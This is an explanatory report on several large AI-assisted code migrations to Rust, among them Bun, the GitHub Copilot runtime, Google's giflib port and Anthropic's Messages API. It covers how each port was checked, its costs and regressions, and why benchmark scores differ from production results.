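Zig's `assert` is an ordinary function, so its argument runs in every build. Rust removes `debug_assert!` and everything inside it from release builds, so the `insert_stale` call no longer ran for users, and live reloading broke in some React projects. An agent had also left a placeholder value in the code, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded that limit.

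Some differences were improvements. One test expected an error for a file with 25,000 nested tables because the Zig version ran out of stack space on it. The Rust version used less stack space and parsed the file correctly, so it failed the test. Sumner also lists 128 bugs that the Rust version fixes.

At the time of Sumner's account, about 27,000 of the 780,000 lines of Rust were in unsafe blocks. The team plans to make the code more idiomatic later. After the merge, the team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and fuzzed Bun's parsers 100 billion times, which led to about 15 fixes.

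There is some outside evidence that the port is in real use. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code, which runs on Bun.

### The GitHub Copilot runtime

The Copilot runtime is the harness behind GitHub's coding agent. It manages sessions, tools and model calls, and code editors such as VS Code also use it. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes a rewrite of the runtime in Rust that would have been too expensive before agents.

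GitHub translated its program piece by piece, whereas Sumner replaced all of Bun's Zig at once. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the team used N-API, an interface through which Node.js programs call compiled code, so the half-translated program could keep running and GitHub kept releasing new versions throughout. The port took about 14.5 weeks, roughly nine times as long as Bun's, for a similar amount of Rust. Sumner had rejected translating piece by piece because it adds connecting code that somebody must later delete.

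GitHub promoted its Rust port of the Copilot runtime as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". In *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, Jovanović (2026) says this is true only in a narrow sense. Stephen Toub led the port, but teammates reviewed the work and wrote the code that connects the runtime to other languages. The frequently quoted $120,000 covers only tokens, not salaries.

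Jovanović also notes that no one read all 800,000 lines. The team merged 128 pull requests (sets of changes submitted for approval). If these contained all the new code, they averaged over 6,000 lines each, too many to read closely. Human reviewers of the port therefore mostly checked the process and selected code.

In GitHub's own benchmarks, the Rust version is 3 to 6 times faster when it runs as a separate program, and 6 to 21 times faster when it runs inside the program that uses it. Running it inside the other program is still optional.

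The 800,000-line figure is the size of the translated code, whereas benchmarks usually report the size of the source program. Bun's code grew by about 46% when it moved from Zig to Rust, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

### giflib

Google's port of giflib, a C library that decodes GIF images, is tiny by comparison, but it had the most thorough check of any in the table. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* presents the rewrite as a way to reduce memory-safety vulnerabilities, and a Taiwanese news report, 何 (2026), *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞*, gives the details.

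Two engineers had Gemini translate a GIF-decoding library, about 3,000 lines of C, into Rust. They kept the original function names so that existing C programs could still call it. Gemini made mistakes about which code owned which memory, especially where Rust and C meet, and the engineers corrected them. They then decoded more than 30 million real GIF files with both versions and required the images to match bit for bit.

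A sample this large supports a numerical claim that an ordinary test suite cannot. If a translation differs from the original on a share p of all files, then n randomly chosen files will all match with probability

(1 − p)^n

This falls below 5% once p is larger than about 3/n. If the final version matched on all 30 million files, it very probably differs on fewer than one in 10 million files of the same kind. The formula requires a random sample of real inputs, so it doesn't apply to tests that a developer chose. It also doesn't cover files that an attacker has built to break the decoder.

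Google used differential fuzzing to cover unusual files, running it 200 million times in six days. The fuzzing found two faults in the original C, an edge case in the decompression code and a buffer overflow introduced by an earlier patch. Outside researchers later reported the overflow as a vulnerability, but Google had already switched its production systems to Rust.

A benchmark that treats the original program as always correct could have counted either difference against the Rust version, but an engineer at Google could decide which program was wrong.

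The new decoder is about as fast as the old one. Google also removed the sandboxes that had isolated image decoding. This reduced delays on the slowest requests, but any remaining mistake in the library's unsafe code could now do more damage.

### The Messages API

Customers' programs and Anthropic's own products use Claude through the Messages API. Its traffic grew about 1,800-fold between early 2024 and autumn 2026, so processor use per request matters a great deal. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a first version of the core request path in about a week.

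Anthropic contrasts this port with Bun's. A program with a comprehensive test suite is hard to translate but easy to check, whereas a live service may be hard to check even if it is easy to translate, because its users come to rely on quirks that no test covers.

In April, the tests missed many differences between the two versions. *Same reply, different turn* (Foma, 2026), which summarises Anthropic's account, reports that the Rust version passed about 98% of its tests, but only about a quarter of the inputs compared on production traffic matched. "Inputs" here probably means what each version prepares for the model from a customer's request.

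Both figures can be right because a single request uses many parts of the program, so small error rates add up, as they do in all-or-nothing scoring. A 2% chance of error in each of 69 independent behaviours would make about three-quarters of requests differ. One mistake in a step that most requests share could do the same.

Anthropic used the Python version to check the Rust one, in roughly these steps:

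1. The two versions process the same production request, and the system compares the inputs they produce.
2. The model runs once. Its answers vary from run to run, so if each version called the model separately, their replies would differ even if the Rust code were perfect.
3. The system replays the recorded output to the Rust version and compares how the two versions handle it.
4. Teams of Claude agents trace the differences to their causes and fix them.

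Someone also has to sort the mismatches in a comparison like this. Each may be a fault in the new version, a harmless variation such as a timestamp, or a bug in the old version. The new version may even need to reproduce an old bug if customers' programs depend on it.

Anthropic announced the finished migration on 25 November, so the first version took about a week of a project that lasted at least seven months. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026) attributes the delay before release to testing and human review. Some of the time presumably went to parts of the API outside the core path. The finished version uses about 70% less processor time per request, so the same machines could handle roughly three times as many requests if processor time were the only limit.

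Replaying recorded output can hide errors. Foma sent Anthropic's Python client library an invented reply that requested a weather forecast lookup, with the reply's final event cut off. The client carried out the lookup when the header gave the length of the shortened reply, but reported an error and looked nothing up when the header gave the original length, although the text it received was the same. A replay that sets the length to match the recording can therefore make a broken connection look like a complete reply. The experiment doesn't show that Anthropic's system has this problem, but it does show that comparing the text of replies is not enough to catch it.

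### Success means something different in production

Some of the gap between these ports and benchmark scores comes from different definitions of success. Bun passed every test it was given, so it would have passed the fixed checks in SWE Refactor Bench. But it had at least 19 regressions, and that benchmark's six verifiers would probably have found at least one. Sumner's team could fix the faults after users reported them and still call the port a success, while a benchmark scores a translation when the agent submits it.

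The organisations also chose programs that suited the method. In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, Arie van Deursen criticises a Microsoft job advertisement that set a goal of one engineer translating a million lines of code in a month. He calls it dangerously naive to think that a few engineers with AI can modernise multi-million-line codebases in months.

One engineer and his agents added about a million lines in 11 days when they ported Bun, but he had written the original program, and it had an excellent test suite. Many old systems have neither advantage, so a US agency that struggles to hire people who understand its COBOL can't assume that its port would go the same way.

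### What a benchmark could reproduce

Bun's port cost about 31 cents per line of Zig, compared with about 2 cents per line of C for Intel's first translation of libgit2 and less than 2 cents per line of the original Go for Opus 4.7's reconstruction of gotree. At Bun's rate, one attempt at all of RepoMod-Bench's 1.6 million lines would cost nearly $500,000. Benchmark developers could afford that rate for one or two large programs, but hardly for 21 programs and several models.

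Test feedback is easier to reproduce, and MirrorCode already provides it through visible tests. Bun's agents could run the whole test suite and turn each failure into a task, while RepoMod-Bench's agents saw no tests and often stopped early. This is probably the most important difference for large programs.

Some teams start without good tests. For Anthropic's internal tool, Mike Krieger had Claude write a script that ran seven realistic tasks on both versions and compared the results. Claude then designed a larger test suite and ran it on four successive nights, fixing what failed. Anthropic's migration guide describes the port as a weekend's work, but the whole process apparently took longer, since testing alone ran for four nights. The guide also recommends running such test suites on deliberately broken code to check that the tests fail.

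Researchers can easily test newer models by rerunning an old benchmark. Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, several generations newer than the Opus 4.5 that RepoMod-Bench tested. Vals AI's scores rose during 2026, which suggests that better models explain a good part of the gap. It is unclear how much they explain, because nobody seems to have repeated one of these ports with an older model and the same budget.

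Human steering is harder to put into a benchmark. Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the agents' output and changing their instructions when he saw a recurring mistake. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026), which openly favours the rewrite, praises this procedure and rejects the idea that a single prompt produced the translation. An evaluator could build the reviewing agents and the trial run into a harness and give every model the same porting guide, but human intervention would make runs hard to compare because scores would also depend on the engineer's skill.

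A benchmark has no customers, so it can't fully reproduce a gradual release, but it could record real inputs and keep some hidden, as long as the data contained no private information. Google's GIF files are a good model for this because a decoder needs only the file. A live service is harder to test this way because a request may depend on earlier requests or change stored data. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026) describes another such port, in which Microsoft moved a service from Python to Rust while it was live.

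Published ports also leave out most failures. Krieger ran his whole migration three times and discarded the first two results. A benchmark that allowed one attempt would have scored the first. Anthropic's guide reports that its developers migrated ten code packages in a month, but not how many migrations they abandoned, so their success rate can't be calculated.
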